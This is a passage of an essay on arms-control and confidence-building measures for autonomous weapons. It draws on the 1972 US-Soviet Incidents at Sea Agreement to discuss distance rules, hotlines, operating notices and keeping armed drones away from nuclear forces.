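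Some limits need no inspection, because an army benefits from them whatever its rival does. A pause after two attacks, a reliable self-deactivation timer and gradual deployment all make a faulty weapon less likely to kill its owner's troops, so armies have good reason to keep these limits in peacetime. Requiring approval before defensive fire is much harder to sustain, since a state that does so alone may lose ships.

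### Agreements that need less trust

Rivals can also agree on how their forces behave when they meet, and each side can see whether the other complies. The best model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their ships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan.

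Under the agreement, ships watching the other navy had to keep a safe distance. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. They had to use agreed signals to show what they were doing, and each government normally gave three to five days' warning of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss violations. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or their weapons, so neither side had to admit inspectors.

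Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It might require an uncrewed ship to identify itself as uncrewed, keep a minimum distance from the other side's vessels, and respond in a set way to a signal to back off. Observers could see a ship break these rules without inspecting its code.

Distance is especially valuable because it gives people time. Two drone boats five kilometres apart, each heading towards the other at 20 metres a second, take about two minutes to meet, which is long enough for a person to assess the situation and intervene. The rule helps less against missiles, because one flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds.

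Rivals can also exploit recognisable behaviour. If a drone always turns away when another vessel comes within 500 metres, a rival can herd it out of a disputed area without firing a shot. Governments could instead have the drone hold its position and call for a person. The 1972 agreement did not always prevent deliberate pressure either. In February 1988 Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow rejected the American claim to a right of passage there. Neither side fired, and the agreement remained in force.

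Hotlines would help mainly after a clash. A 20-second exchange between swarms would be over before leaders could call each other, but a call may stop them from ordering a second round. This works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A hotline would be more useful if both sides had agreed beforehand what evidence to exchange, such as the sealed record of the attack.

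Governments could also announce where and when autonomous weapons will operate, much as they warn shipping about missile tests. A rival that knew armed drones were patrolling an area until Friday could keep its crews away and would be less surprised to encounter the drones there. But an announcement would also show an enemy where to look. States might accept this for exercises and for patrols meant to be seen, but would be unlikely to accept it for submarines or drones whose value depends on staying hidden.

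The most useful rule would keep armed autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces, including missile submarines, mobile launchers, and the radars and satellites that warn of an attack. It would go further than existing promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, which allow a drone to follow a missile submarine. Each side would gain from the other's compliance because each has nuclear forces to protect.

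Such a rule would be easiest to enforce near ports and on land, where both sides can watch who comes close. In the open ocean, a state may not know that a drone is following its submarine, and telling the rival which waters to avoid would reveal where the submarine patrols. A first agreement could therefore be limited to the approaches to submarine bases and the areas around fixed warning radars, whose locations are already known.
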